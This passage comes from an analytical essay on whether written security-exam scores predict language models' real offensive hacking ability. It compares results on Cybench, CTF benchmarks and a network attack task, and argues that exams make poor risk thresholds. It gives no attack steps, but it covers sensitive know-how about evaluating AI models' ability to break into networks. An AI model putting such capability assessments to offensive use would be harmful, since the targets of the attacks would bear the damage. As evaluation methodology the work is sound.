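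These Cybench results can also be compared with Keppler and colleagues' exam scores for four models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. The correlation with Cybench is 0.54 for the Cisco questions and ranges from −0.47 to 0.83 across all six question sets. Again, the sample is far too small, and the two studies may have used different versions of some models.

The table below pairs the published results for each model. A dash means the studies discussed here give no score. The last column gives one more hands-on result for each model. "Base" is Sanz-Gómez and colleagues' set of 23 easier challenges. Where a model has two Cybench scores, the first is from Sanz-Gómez and colleagues and the second is from Lin and colleagues, who used the CyAgent scaffold.

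| Model | Cisco questions | Ji and colleagues' questions, with options | Cybench | Another hands-on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 79.2% | – | Points in 2 of 4 hacking events |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 85.9% | – | 39 of 100 on InterCode-CTF |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.0% | – | 10% | 45% on Base |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | – | 18% | 54% on Base |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | – | 28%, 45.9% | 58% on Base |
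| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5% | – | 46%, 55% | 75% on Base |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | Never solved Zero Energy |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | Solved Zero Energy in 11 of 11 runs |

*NYU CTF Bench* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and other models on hands-on challenges from a student competition. GPT-3.5 scored points in the 2022 qualifiers and finals but none in either 2023 event. There is no comparable percentage for GPT-3.5.

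Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best Cisco score of the 45 models, but it solved fewer than half as many Cybench challenges as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hands-on scores are also unstable. GPT-5's two Cybench results differ by 18 points, which equals the gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B in the first study. A test for correlation should therefore use hands-on results from a single scaffold.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) makes a similar comparison for GPT-4o, reporting that it scored 87.83% on Ji and colleagues' multiple-choice questions and 19.5% on actual hacking tasks. GPT-4 Turbo is the safer example because Ji and colleagues used it for most of their own hands-on tests.

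The *OCCULT* framework (Kouremetis et al., 2025) could also be used to compare exam scores with offensive ability, because it includes both questions about offensive operations and a simulated network. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered over 90% of the questions in OCCULT's test of knowledge about attackers. That score alone doesn't show whether the model could carry out attacks.

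A proper study would not be hard to run. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}0.5}\right)^2+3\approx 29$$

models. Keppler and colleagues already have exam scores for 45, so someone would only have to run those models on a set of hacking tasks with one scaffold.

### Why an exam may say more about a person

GPT-3.5 beat the five students in Ji and colleagues' study by 16 points on multiple-choice questions. On questions without answer options, its lead shrank to less than 3 points, well within the margin of error. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice scores would have expected GPT-3.5 to be clearly better on both kinds of question.

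The comparison is rough because the students had two hours for 120 questions each, and people graded their open answers while a model graded GPT-3.5's. But the result fits the earlier point that people often know a tool from using it, while a model may only have read about it. A person who knows a port scanner's options has probably also seen scans fail and had to work out why, so a right answer suggests they have used the tool. It is weaker evidence of this for people who study from exam dumps.

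*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) offers some support for the idea that practice carries over to the job. Penetration testers say they use what they learned on practice systems when they attack real ones. Companies also tend to have similar networks (over 90% of the world's thousand largest rely on Active Directory), so testers keep finding the same mistakes.

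Their argument can also count in favour of models. If much of penetration testing is matching a new system to a known pattern, a model that has read about enough systems should be good at it. Happe and Cito cite a 2024 benchmark in which agents solved challenges when similar ones were well documented on the web. Knowledge from text seems to help with attacks when the target resembles something in the text.

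Certificates can also be compared directly with job performance, although the sample is tiny. Lin and colleagues list the certificates of the ten professionals they tested on the university network. The five OSCP holders averaged 59.3 points and the other five averaged 63.2, so holding the OSCP made no visible difference. Professionals with more certificates tended to score higher. The three highest scorers listed eight, five and seven, while nobody else listed more than three. The correlation between the number of certificates and the score is 0.86 for all ten professionals and 0.76 without the winner, who had a head start.

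This doesn't show that passing exams makes people better testers, since someone with eight certificates has probably also worked longer and practised more. An employer can still use the certificates as a sign of skill without knowing the cause. A model's exam score isn't a sign of the same experience, because a model can pass eight exams in an afternoon. All ten people were working professionals, so the comparison can't show whether a certificate separates competent testers from incompetent ones. Happe and Cito point out that there are few empirical studies of how penetration testers work, which makes the result hard to check.

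### The ceiling effect

An exam can't separate two models that both get nearly everything right, as the scores on CyberMetric80 showed. The same problem would almost certainly arise with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the CEH, though this is an inference because neither has a known score on any of the written exams discussed here. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol would get 96% of CEH questions right and GPT-6 Astra 98%. Both would pass every version, and the expected gap on one 125-question exam would be 2.5 questions, with a standard error of 2.7. It would take about 1,140 questions for each model, or nine whole exams, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas Zero Energy separated the two models completely.

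Hands-on tests have ceilings too. Google's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks, and by the end of 2024 *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* considered the benchmark saturated. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* cites the gradual saturation of existing security benchmarks as a reason to build a harder one. Even Zero Energy can no longer separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra by success rate, only by time and cost. It also can't separate GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-3.5, because Sol failed and GPT-3.5 surely would have too.

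A harder written exam, such as Keppler and colleagues' PRO version, would restore some of the score differences between strong models. Those scores would still measure knowledge, and it would be just as uncertain whether that knowledge predicts the ability to carry out attacks.

### What a written score still shows

An attacker needs some basic knowledge, such as what a port is. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, a store of hacking knowledge raised GPT-4 Turbo's result from 39 challenges to 61. But a lack of basic knowledge no longer seems to hold strong models back. Happe and Cito report that by early 2025, models knew enough to attack a simulated company network without such a store. The remaining problem was that results varied from run to run.

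Scores on different tests also tend to rise together, because newer and larger models are better at most things. If someone tested every OpenAI model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the written scores would very likely correlate with hacking ability, but so would the release dates. An exam score is useful as a predictor only if it improves on a prediction made from the release date alone. Among models of about the same age, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a higher Cisco score went with weaker hacking ability.

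Even a low score, which presumably reflects missing knowledge, can be a poor predictor of offensive ability. GPT-5 got barely half of the Fortinet NSE questions right, yet when it ran in ARTEMIS on the university network, it finished ahead of five of the ten professionals. It may lack some of the knowledge the exam tests, but that evidently didn't matter much on that network.

The same may be true of Zero Energy, although the models that solved it have no known Fortinet scores. An agent can also make up for missing knowledge during an attack by trying a command, reading the error message and correcting the command, which a chatbot can't do in an exam. A low score on one company's products is therefore a good reason not to trust a chatbot's advice about those products, but it is weak evidence that an agent can't break into a network.

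GPT-3.5's 30% on GPEN is more relevant to offensive ability than some other low scores, because GPEN covers the core of penetration testing. The result is consistent with GPT-3.5's failure to score any points in the 2023 hacking events, but ten questions are too few to establish much.

### What a score can support

Exam scores are most useful for choosing a study aid, because a learner mainly needs correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.5% on the Cisco questions, so it got about one in ten wrong, and a beginner can't tell which answers are wrong from the way they are written. Ji and colleagues suggest using models as tutors for hacking competitions, which seems sensible where students can try out the advice on a practice machine.

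A score can also help check what a model knows. A company choosing a chatbot for its network staff could test several on questions about the products it uses. It should write the questions itself, so that leaked answers don't affect the scores, rather than rely on a general security exam.

Comparing a chatbot with a job applicant is much harder to justify. Suppose both score 85% on the CEH. The applicant's score, unlike the chatbot's, comes with a work history, probably some practice, and the ability to run the tools and notice that a login has failed. A manager who wants to know whether an agent could do a junior tester's work should give them both the same test network and have someone check their reports.

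A written exam score is a bad basis for a risk threshold, the level of ability at which a company or government restricts a model. A threshold of 80% on Keppler and colleagues' Cisco questions would have restricted Llama 3.1 405B, at 80.6%, but not Qwen3 32B, at 79.0%, although their scores differ by three or four questions. The scores would also have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro as more dangerous than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Claude solved far more of the Cybench challenges. Every leading model would probably exceed the threshold by now.

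Evaluators could still use a written exam as a quick first filter and run the longer hands-on tests only on models that pass. A model that can't answer basic questions about ports and passwords is unlikely to carry out a long attack. But this filter would remove very few models, since even one as small as Llama 3.2 3B scored 84% on CyberMetric80.
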